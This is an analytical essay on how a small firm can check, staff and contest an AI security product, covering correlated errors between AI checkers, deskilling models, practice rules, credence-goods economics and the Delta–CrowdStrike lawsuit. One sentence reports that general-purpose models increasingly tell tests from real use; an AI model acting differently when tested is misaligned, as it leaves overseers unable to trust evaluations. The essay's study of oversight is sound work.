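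In its statement on withdrawing, Palo Alto Networks said its product had detected 100% of the attackers' techniques in the previous two rounds of the evaluation, without delays or configuration changes. SecurityWeek quotes a general warning that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the favourable parts of its results, used settings no real customer would choose, or treated the evaluation as a competition. The office manager cannot tell whether this applies to a particular claim. She also cannot use the results to see whether a product is getting worse, since Clancy says each year's test differs too much from the last.

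Newer tests may be easier to use. Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026) reports that the British laboratory SE Labs began attacking products in July 2026 for a programme called PIVOT and expects to publish results in January 2027. The participants include CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks. PIVOT separates products that stop an attack early from those that detect it but let the attacker carry on, the difference that matters most to a firm with nobody on duty at night. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a press release, describes a test by another laboratory, AV-Comparatives, that simply passes or fails each product. The results are easy to understand, but 11 of the 14 products passed, so they rule out few choices.

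In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester defends independent tests by arguing that security products can be a black box. But published results describe how a product performed in a laboratory, and the buyer's installation may collect fewer logs or have half its features switched off. For a thirty-person firm, the most useful public test would use the default settings, since the firm will probably keep them.

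### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could recheck all 10,000 closed alerts, so the buyer would not need a sample. This audit would work well if the second AI made different mistakes from the first. If it missed the same attacks, its agreement would make the buyer more confident without revealing them.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across many models, two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same company did this more often, but so did more accurate models, so the problem may not fade as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, though that comparison was exploratory and used only 46 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian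 Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

None of these studies is about security, and the 87% doesn't apply to it. Those questions had several wrong answers, but an alert is either an attack or harmless, so two systems that both get it wrong always agree. The useful figure would be how often a second system fails on the alerts the first one got wrong. The Colombian study is more encouraging on this, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so at least one other model was right on most of those. Voting didn't make use of those correct answers, but a person could have by looking into the questions on which the models disagreed. In security, that person would have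 to be able to investigate an alert, and the firm of thirty has nobody who can.

A buyer without such a person might still be able to estimate how many attacks were missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Two AI systems could serve as the two catches. If each finds 80 real attacks and they have 64 in common, the estimated total is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. Together the systems have found 96, so both have missed about four.

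Estimating the total number of attacks from the overlap between two systems' detections works only if the systems fail independently. Suppose there were 100 attacks and two similar systems each found 80, of which 76 were the same. The estimate would be about 84 (80 × 80 ÷ 76), which is also the number they found between them. The buyer would conclude that the two systems together had missed almost nothing, when they had missed 16 attacks.

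AI checkers can also raise false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments in which AI models checked compliance work. Elaborate accounts of how the work had been done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the models overlook errors, which many people had feared. In triage, a checker that wrongly rejected correct work would reopen harmless alerts and send them to the office manager. The models in that experiment could always see the evidence of an error, but a security checker that reads only the first system's report may never see the log that shows the mistake.

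A second AI is therefore more promising if it comes from a different developer and works from the raw logs. The buyer would still need to stage attacks to find out how many of the first system's misses the second one catches. These attacks would have to look realistic, because general-purpose models now more often tell tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*.

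### What the buyer still has to know

Premise 2 is too strong, because a buyer with no expertise can pay someone to test whether its system detects a particular attack. Such a buyer will find it much harder to learn how often the system misses attacks in general.

For the firm of thirty, a simple test might be useful. With the clerk's permission, a tester could sign in to her email from abroad at three in the morning and set up a rule that forwards her invoices. This is like the shopkeeper opening the back door while the alarm is on, but it is easier to get wrong. If the tester uses a new account, the AI has no record of that person's usual hours and countries, so the result shows little about how well it protects the clerk. If the tester connects through a well-known anonymising service, the AI may raise an alert for that reason alone, whereas a careful thief would rent an internet address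 in the clerk's own town.

The office manager needs to know enough to ask about all of this, though not how to do it herself. She also has to choose a tester who did not sell the firm its security tool, in a market that interviewees for the UK skills survey found confusing, and check that the vendor's contract allows the test.

The test requires some knowledge of the business that she has and the tester lacks. She knows that a changed bank account number would cost the firm more than a week without its website would, so she can say which attack to try first. She also knows who uses each computer and who could authorise shutting one down at night. At the government organisation that CISA tested, a real alert went unanswered partly because nobody could work out who owned a server. A list of computers and their owners might have helped, and a firm of thirty people could write one in an afternoon.

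Acting on the result takes more expertise. If no alert appears, the vendor may have left the relevant feature switched off, the firm's subscription may not include it, the system may not collect the right log, or the AI may have classified the sign-in as harmless. The firm can fix the first three problems by changing a setting or paying more, but the last may be a reason to change products. Only someone who can read the logs can tell these causes apart, so the firm should ask the tester to diagnose the failure as part of the job and to test again after the repair.

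If an alert does appear, it may have arrived at 3:14 a.m. in an inbox that nobody opens until nine. The AI would have passed the test even though the thief had access to the invoices for nearly six hours.

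## Why an organisation may rationally keep too few people who can check

Diagnosing a failed test and rechecking the alerts an AI has closed both require someone who can read the logs. Several economic models suggest that a careful, well-informed company that already employs such people could choose to let their skills fade, and that a better AI would give it more reason to. If that is right, Premise 1 does not depend on managers being lazy or misled.

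### The practice that automation removes

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator was meant to step in when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet taking over demands more skill than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong with the process. Bainbridge also argued that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In an early description of never-skilling, the paper reported concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

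Operators also struggle to supervise automatic control. Engineers install it because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual, apparently to practise.

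Bainbridge mostly advised the people who design such systems. Economists have since asked whether an organisation that fully understood the problem would pay to fix it.

### How a better checker makes skill worth less

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to catch a particular kind of error, which in security could be an attack hidden among harmless alerts. The paper focuses mainly on verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect that error without the checker.

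The model measures how well someone can tell attacks from harmless alerts with an index called d′ ("d-prime"), which takes account of both missed attacks and false alarms. A d′ of zero is no better than guessing. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

d′² = baseline + people's capability + checker's contribution

The baseline is what people would notice without any special training, and Gan and Gan set it at 0.25. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless alerts, it detects this share of attacks:

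detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, and 1.645 is the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. A d′ of 1.645 therefore means catching half the attacks.

Capability fades unless the organisation renews it, with 85% surviving from one period to the next in the main illustration. The organisation can add capability by training people or by letting them do some routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the AI. It chooses how much of each to do to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed attacks, knowing that skills fade and that the checker sometimes fails.

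A better checker changes this choice because it leaves less for people to catch. For a team with a capability of 2.46, one more unit of capability would raise detection from 72% to 79% with the weakest checker in the illustration, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the best. The extra unit costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the better checker buys less capability.

The table shows the state three organisations reach after their checkers have worked for a long time without a break, and what happens when the checkers then fail. The figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from measurements.

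| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| People's capability | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

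An organisation that skipped hiring altogether would detect 12.6% of attacks at the start of an outage, the rate for people who had never been trained. The organisation with the best checker once had reason to train experts, but at that point it detects only nine percentage points more. It catches up fairly quickly because, in this illustration, it starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period.

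The result depends on people adding something even while the checker works, so that the two can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make experts more valuable. In the model, this can happen if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3% of harmless alerts), as many security teams have to. It doesn't happen if the checker could find at least half of the attacks without trained staff, which a buyer would presumably expect.

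Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed. This is realistic for an outage or a cancelled contract, but not for an AI that appears to work while missing a new kind of attack. They further assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, which would be too optimistic if intruders learned of an outage or caused one.

Nobody has tested the whole mechanism. The studies of colonoscopy and pilots are consistent with it, but Gan and Gan accept that neither isolates it. They propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and testing the teams repeatedly without the tool.

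### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation could instead set a minimum standard for outages and work out how much skill it needs. Suppose it wants to detect half of all attacks unaided, with false alarms on 5% of harmless alerts. This takes a d′ of 1.645. Squaring that and subtracting the baseline gives the capability its people must supply:

1.645² − 0.25 ≈ 2.46

They need this much throughout the outage, not just on the first day. Suppose that 10% of capability fades each period and that new training takes four periods to count. The existing skill must cover the current period and the next three, so it fades three times before help arrives:

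2.46 / 0.9³ ≈ 3.37

An organisation that started with a capability of 2.46 would be down to 1.79 by the fourth period and would detect about 41% of attacks. One that started with 3.37 would detect about 60% at first and still detect half in the fourth period. If 15% of capability faded each period, as in the table, an organisation would have to start with 4.0 to still detect half by then. Detecting 90% instead of 50% would take a capability of 8.31, even before allowing for any fading.

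The organisation can keep fewer people who can check if trainees will qualify in time, or if staff regain skill by working manually during the outage. But training that starts only after the tool fails doesn't help during the first four periods. Nobody seems to have measured how fast analysts lose the ability to detect threats unaided, so for now the formula is more useful for identifying what to measure than for planning staffing.

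### Fallback skill and workers who can leave

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats skill more like insurance. In its model, a firm's workers are worse than its AI at a task, and the firm decides how much of the work to route through them. Routing work through them lowers output today but leaves them more skilled in the next period, when the AI may fail and they may have to work alone. If the workers have no other possible employer, the firm invests less in their skill when it expects the AI to be more reliable. The AI's quality when it works doesn't affect this investment, because without other employers the workers' skill matters only when the AI is unavailable.

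This model and Gan and Gan's seem to contradict each other because they fit different ways of setting up a security tool. If analysts review the AI's verdicts, their skill is useful even while the AI works, but becomes less valuable as the AI gets more accurate. If the product closes alerts without anyone seeing them, analysts are needed only when it fails, so the firm's incentive to train them depends on how often it expects failures.

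Singh, Ghosh and Dai then add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages. Workers prefer the job that will teach them more, so offering training helps a firm attract them. A single firm would put most effort into its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to train to a useful level. A firm with a competitor may instead favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. But a trained worker can take the skill to the rival. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, both firms invest no more in training than a single firm would, and typically less.

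In one example, one firm engages its workers fully, which trains them, and the other does not engage its workers at all. The firm that trains nobody earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47, because it can later employ people the other has trained. The example uses a single set of parameters, so it shows only that this can happen. Still, it suggests why the organisations in the SANS survey might prefer hiring experienced staff to developing juniors, even if they would all like there to be more experienced staff.

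Singh, Ghosh and Dai assume that employing the worker is always profitable and ask only how much to involve her. Their model therefore leaves out the decision that matters most to a small, growing firm with AI defences, which is whether to employ a specialist at all when a bank might hire her away two years later.

### Knowingly choosing a loss

Caosun and Aral (2026) argue in *The Augmentation Trap* that it can be rational to let workers lose skill. In their model, a decision-maker chooses how heavily a worker uses AI and correctly foresees how much skill the worker will lose. The decision-maker may still adopt the AI and end up with a less productive worker than before. This is because the gains come immediately and can outweigh losses that come years later, for anyone who values the present somewhat more than the future.

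This trade is reasonable if the person who makes the decision also bears the loss. Caosun and Aral call it a trap when someone else decides. In one illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years chooses nearly twice as much AI use as a worker planning ten more years in the career would, and the worker's long-run skill ends up 14% lower than if the worker had chosen. A head of IT who buys an AI security product could similarly take credit for the savings and leave before anyone needs the lost skill.

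Warning managers about deskilling would not change this, since the manager in the model already knows about it. Caosun and Aral suggest linking part of managers' pay to how skilled their staff are several years later, and testing people without AI, because output rises at first whether or not skill is falling. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends their model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In its baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but by then its capacity for work the AI does not cover has fallen by 41%. These dates depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI takes over expert tasks.

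### Starting with no skill at all

The thirty-person firm has no in-house security skill to lose, so in Gan and Gan's illustration it would detect 12.6% of attacks until someone finished training or outside help arrived. Whether starting with no skill also matters in the long run depends on the model.

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation's starting capability does not affect where it ends up. Simulated organisations that started with zero capability trained people until they reached the same range as any other with the same checker. A low reserve of people who can check therefore reflects current costs and risks in the model, and would rise if these changed. Such an organisation might depend on vendors for years, but its past would not be what kept it dependent.

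In other models, skill can end up either high or low. In one version of Caosun and Aral's model, AI helps novices much more than experts, so novices use it more, learn less and then need it even more. Workers who start below a threshold lose all their skill, while those above it reach their full potential. In their example the threshold is a third of that potential, and the firm of thirty would be well below it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) also finds that small differences in initial skill can lead to very different results, and that a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill.

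Dependence could then outlast its cause. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds that a period of low prices can leave people relying on AI after prices return to their old level, because they have lost the skill to work without it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a similar effect that disappears if people keep practising enough while using AI.

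These models come closest to expressing Premise 5, the claim that a buyer's inabilities sustain one another, in mathematical form, but they are entirely theoretical. Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces the skill a worker builds up, which is hard to reconcile with the good quiz results of the programmers who questioned their assistant. They also use as their baseline a worker who would have practised to full potential without AI, and the firm of thirty would not have had such a worker.

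The cost of a first hire is probably a bigger obstacle than any of these feedback loops. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation can buy skill in tiny amounts. With the middle checker, it gives up on training only if it bears less than 3.4% of the harm from missed attacks. A real firm can send its office manager on a course, but the next step up is hiring a specialist at around £55,000 a year.

### When others bear the harm, or the tool rarely fails

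If a thief uses the clerk's email to send customers new bank details, the customers may lose the money. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker fails, the organisation detects 23% of attacks instead of 50%. Making firms liable for their customers' losses would reduce this gap but would not remove the whole problem, because the organisation that fell to 21.5% with the best checker already bore all the harm.

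The checker in that illustration is out of action a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. Commercial security services presumably fail far less often, which would give an organisation that weighs costs against expected harm even less reason to keep people in practice.

Rare failures also make practice harder to come by. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's model, workers learn partly from stepping in when the AI fails, and the share of work a firm must route through them to stop their skill declining is

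γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. In one example (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), the share rises from 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time to 92% when it fails only 5% of the time. A firm with a very reliable AI would therefore have to give up most of the benefit of automation to keep its people skilled for a failure it hardly expects. This is close to Bainbridge's point that the best automation may need the most operator training.

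Setting a minimum standard for in-house skill doesn't require an estimate of how likely a failure is. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always being able to detect half of attacks unaided. Organisations with the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill to do this, so the standard adds nothing to their costs. It adds about 15% for the organisation with the best checker, which still spends about a third less in total than the one with the middle checker (0.81 against 1.20 per period, counting the harm from missed attacks). In this illustration, an organisation could buy the better AI, keep a reasonable reserve of skill and still spend much less.

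### Why a small reserve may be enough

A company that keeps few people who can check may be making the right choice. Averaged over working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of attacks, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It misses more during outages (41.3% against 23.0%), but outages are a small enough part of the total that its average is still lower. Its reserve of people who can check is too small only if somebody cares more about the worst weeks than about the average, as a hospital or a water utility probably should.

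Gan and Gan also point out that an organisation may need no human reserve for an outage if it has a second checker, can get outside experts in time, or can safely delay decisions or suspend the service. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, which rules out an aircraft in flight. The firm of thirty falls between these cases because it can't turn off its email for a month, but it could block sign-ins from abroad and confirm every change of bank details by telephone. A second AI would help only if it stayed available and did not make the same mistakes as the first.

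Treating more alerts as threats can also make up for missing skill. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of harmless alerts during an outage, its detection rate at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. By the same formula, the rate for untrained people would rise from 12.6% to about 37%. A firm with 100 alerts a month would have roughly 20 false alarms instead of five, which is tiresome but manageable if the response is only a password reset.

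The reserve has to last only until protection returns. If the vendor goes bankrupt and the firm can install a rival product within days, it does not need people who could work unaided for a year. Being able to replace the product therefore matters more to a small firm than being able to do the product's job by hand. However, measures that start when an outage begins do not help against attacks that a working system misses. Those require precautions that are always in place, such as the telephone calls, or someone who can check the system while it is running.

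### Practice minimums for reactor operators and pilots

In some industries, employers don't get to decide how much practice is worth paying for. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a licensed operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. According to Gan and Gan, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, and all operators take an annual operating test. Operators also rehearse emergencies, using a simulator where necessary. The events listed on FindLaw, a legal reference site, include the malfunction of an automatic control system.

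US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though eCFR's *Pilot qualification* allows them to use an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to requalify under supervision. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that requalifying includes handling an engine failure during takeoff and making an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits.

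Landings are easy to count, but they mainly exercise the control skills that Casner and colleagues found pilots keep anyway. Regulators have found the rest of manual flying harder to track. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found the agency poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

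Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI systems should do a minimum amount of unaided work, take regular unaided tests, and return under supervision if they fall below the minimum. In a security operations centre, each analyst might triage some alerts every week before seeing the AI's verdict, and occasionally face planted attacks. The amount of practice would depend on the detection rate the centre wanted to guarantee, so a team whose test scores stayed high enough could practise less.

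Testing individual analysts would take a lot of time. Gan and Gan calculate the precision of a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless alerts, which would take an analyst 33 hours at ten minutes an alert. If she caught half of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless alerts, her true detection rate at that level of false alarms could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Combining several analysts' results would give a better estimate for the team, but would not show which of them needed more practice.

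A rule setting minimum practice for security analysts would also need someone to enforce it. Regulators can stop a pilot or a reactor operator from working, but people generally don't need a licence to triage alerts. Such minimums therefore seem most realistic for managed providers and vendors, which employ enough analysts to test and can spread the cost over many customers. A customer could ask for the team's unaided test results before signing a contract.

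The thirty-person firm has no detection skill to maintain, but its office manager could practise responding to an alert. Bainbridge thought even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of an industrial process. The office manager would need only a spare laptop and an invented alert to practise ending a session, disconnecting a machine and finding the bank's emergency number.

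## Contesting: disputing a verdict, an incident or a contract

Suppose a thief does get into the clerk's email. A customer pays a £40,000 invoice into the thief's account, and the firm agrees to bear the loss. The office manager remembers buying a product that was supposed to detect unusual sign-ins, and wants to hold the vendor responsible. Settling the dispute means establishing what happened in this case and who is responsible. An audit wouldn't do that, because it estimates how often a system is wrong. Even if the system misses a fifth of all attacks, the vendor might not be responsible for this loss if the firm had switched off the relevant feature.

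Premise 3, that buyers who cannot audit have no evidence to contest with, is therefore too strong. A firm can dispute one incident without knowing the system's error rate, as long as it has good records of that incident.

### What a dispute needs

To contest an incident, the firm needs its own copy of the logs, someone who can read them, the system's reasons for its verdict, and a forum (a person or body that can change the outcome). The firm of thirty has no one to read logs and probably no copy of them. The email service and the vendor hold the records, and often delete them after some months. If the vendor has the only copy, the firm has to rely on its opponent for evidence.

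In principle, a court would hear a claim for £40,000, though not under the low-cost small-claims procedure, which in England and Wales is generally limited to claims of up to £10,000.

Some disputes need much less. If the AI locks the clerk out while she is on holiday, she can telephone the office manager, who can unlock the account. The firm needs no logs to dispute a price rise, but it can bargain only if it has an alternative to the vendor, which is Hirschman's point about exit. A closed alert is the hardest verdict to contest because the firm may never hear about it.

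### Whether an explanation helps someone who cannot check it

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared the short written reasons that AI tools attach to their verdicts with other kinds of explanation. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

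| Explanation shown | Judged correctly | Seconds per alert | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI was | 65% | 18.4 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 18% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 23% |

Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the study cannot show that explanations help. It also doesn't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong, which are the ones that matter in a dispute. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much, although Rajhans recommends these as the main explanation for junior analysts. Bono's phishing trial is more worrying, because analysts missed many attacks that came with a plausible explanation.

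An explanation can still help the office manager if it relies on facts about the business. If the AI closed the alert because the clerk "often works abroad", she knows that this is false and can object without reading any logs. She can also check a statement that the AI would have raised an alert for an unfamiliar phone, by asking which phone the clerk owns. But if the explanation refers to the reputation of a network address, she has no way to check it herself.

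### Why security is a credence good

Economists group goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying, but they have to drink wine to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for a third group, whose quality buyers often cannot verify even after use (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Medical treatment and repairs are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that customers still worry after paying that the expert never did the work or that they never needed it. A managed security provider might charge for a human review that no analyst carried out, or sell protection against attacks the customer is unlikely to face.

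Liability, the standard remedy, is harder to apply to security than to car repair, because a driver notices when the car still won't start, while a security customer may not notice that a defence has failed. According to *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021), earlier theory found that a market with a single seller is efficient and free of fraud if the seller is liable for insufficient treatment. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Making sellers liable helped a great deal, while letting buyers verify what the seller had done helped little. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

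But a seller can be liable only if somebody can tell that what it sold was insufficient. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market in which customers can't judge what they need before or after buying, and finds that there is always some fraud. The thirty-person firm is closer to these customers' position, at least until an attack does visible damage.

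Moral hazard here means that a vendor takes less care because the customer cannot see its work. The term fits most of what could go wrong with an AI product better than "fraud" does, since an honest vendor can miss attacks too. A managed provider has an obvious incentive to rush alerts, because it pays for every minute an analyst spends on them. A software vendor has less room to shortchange one customer when all of them run the same product, though it could save money by using a cheaper model for everyone.

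Nobody seems to have measured moral hazard in managed security. A researcher could measure it by staging identical attacks on customers of one provider, some with their own analysts and some without, and comparing the provider's responses.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

The best-documented dispute over a security product concerns an outage. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its endpoint software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and shops. The cause was a programming error, not an AI verdict, so the case is not evidence about missed attacks. It is useful because one buyer, Delta Air Lines, had nearly everything that the firm of thirty lacks. Everyone could see the failure, CrowdStrike accepted that its update had caused it, and Delta, which cancelled 7,000 flights, could afford a famous trial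 lawyer.

Even so, the two sides disagreed about the cause and the amount. Delta put its loss at about $500 million after fuel savings. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million and asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). US transport officials also investigated Delta's slower recovery but have since closed their inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

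Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, partly because Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. Delta could also pursue a claim of computer trespass. Stempel (2025), in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, reports that a narrowed fraud claim also survived, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the dismissed claims and says the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. Delta presumably stresses gross negligence because courts are less willing to enforce such a cap when gross negligence is proven. CrowdStrike's lawyer still expected Georgia law to limit the damages to single-digit millions.

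The case had not reached trial by June 2026, when CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its quarterly report that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery. In May 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a class action brought by airline passengers.

CrowdStrike's accounts give some idea of what other customers got by complaining. Its annual note, *Commitments and Contingencies*, and the June report together show about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters up to April 2026, after expected insurance payments. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as entirely covered by insurance and "immaterial", an accounting term that could still mean millions of dollars. Many customers also received discounts.

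Some vendors promise compensation in advance. CrowdStrike offers customers of Falcon Complete, its managed service, a limited warranty for certain costs of a breach. The company reports that its warranties and indemnities have not cost it anything material. Its accounts don't show whether this is because few covered customers suffer breaches or because few of them manage to claim.

A small buyer would face the same kind of cap with much weaker evidence. Suppose the firm of thirty pays its vendor £1,800 a year, and the contract limits damages to a year's fees. The firm could then recover at most £1,800, or 4.5% of its £40,000 loss, and a lawyer's first few hours might use that up.

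### Why the customers stayed

A survey firm contacted 100 CrowdStrike customers on the day of the outage, and 44% said they were likely to replace it. By April 2025, only 10% had firm plans to do so and another 24% were still considering it, according to SiliconANGLE's *From product to platform* (2025). CrowdStrike reports its gross retention, the share of recurring revenue it keeps from existing customers. It put this at over 97% for the first full quarter after the outage, down less than half a percentage point (*CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*). CrowdStrike (2025) still reported 97% in June 2025, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August 2026 that the rate had risen.

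Customers might have stayed because they were satisfied or because they were locked in. In favour of lock-in, 81% told the survey firm that moving off CrowdStrike was not so easy. SiliconANGLE, which discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients, attributes this partly to the procedures and staff skills that customers have built around the product. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, according to CrowdStrike, the discounts were also leading to longer contracts, so some customers may have accepted compensation that made it harder to leave.

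But lock-in can't explain why new customers arrived. In a 2025 survey of about 400 customers, 7% were new and 36% were increasing their spending by at least 6%, while 14% were cutting it by that much or leaving. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike added 58% more recurring revenue in a quarter than it had a year earlier. A customer could also reasonably forgive the outage, because it wasn't evidence that Falcon was bad at catching attacks.

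Both explanations are probably true of different customers, and the 97% retention rate can't distinguish between them. It is even less informative about small firms, because it measures revenue rather than customers. If small firms supplied 5% of a vendor's revenue and a fifth of them left, retention would fall by only one percentage point. A better test would follow customers whose contracts happened to expire just after the outage, before they had accepted any discount.

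### What the law gives the buyer

A buyer with little bargaining power may have rights it didn't have to negotiate. In late 2026, the strongest of these rights mostly belong to organisations that already have specialists.

| Law | Buyers who benefit | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Contracts with rights to audit, to get help after an incident and to leave in an orderly way |
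| NIS2, the EU's general cyber security directive | Mainly customers of medium-sized and large providers | Notice, where appropriate, of serious incidents that affect the service |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Customers of medium-sized and large managed providers | Notice of incidents likely to affect them |
| Data protection law, EU and UK | Any organisation whose vendor handles personal data on its behalf | A right to audit how the vendor protects the data |
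| EU AI Act | Few, if any, buyers of security tools | Almost nothing |

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to giving customers what they need in a dispute. Contracts must require the supplier to help with incidents involving its service, either free or at a price set in advance, and to return the customer's data in an accessible format when the contract ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, the customer must also be able to inspect and audit the supplier, and the supplier must continue the service through a transition period when the customer leaves. Financial firms with fewer than ten staff may agree to leave the auditing to an independent third party appointed by the supplier. DORA doesn't establish who was at fault or set compensation.

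NIS2 covers security providers themselves. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a final report, including the likely root cause, within about a month. That report could be valuable evidence, but NIS2 gives customers no right to see it. And if a vendor's AI wrongly closes one alert at a small firm, the vendor might not count this as a significant incident of its own.

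The British bill, still before Parliament in July 2026, takes a similar approach to managed providers. It leaves out most small ones, presumably including many IT support companies that also sell security. A firm that buys only software and has nobody managing its systems may have no managed provider for the rules to cover.

Older laws may be more useful to the clerk's employer. Sign-in records are personal data, so data protection law probably already lets the employer audit how the vendor handles them, though not how many attacks the vendor misses. Under English law, courts can also disregard an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but this may not help if foreign law governs the contract.

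The EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems probably does not cover tools used only for cyber security, even those that guard a hospital or a power company. The Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, as high-risk, but recital 55, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes components meant solely for cyber security. Recitals guide courts without binding them, so a court could in principle read the category more widely. A tool that also evaluated employees' behaviour might be high-risk under the Act's rules on employment, but those rules would mainly protect employees from their employer and would do little for an employer in a dispute with its vendor.

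### Insurers, lawyers and hired investigators

The best objection to Premise 3 is that other people can contest on the buyer's behalf. Insurance worked fairly well for United Airlines, which lost more than 1,600 flights to the CrowdStrike outage. According to its court complaint, described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United had a covered loss of $113.7 million and bore the first $50 million. Seven insurers paid. This kind of policy covers a loss regardless of who caused it, so United did not have to prove that CrowdStrike had been careless. Delta was still trying to prove that in June 2026.

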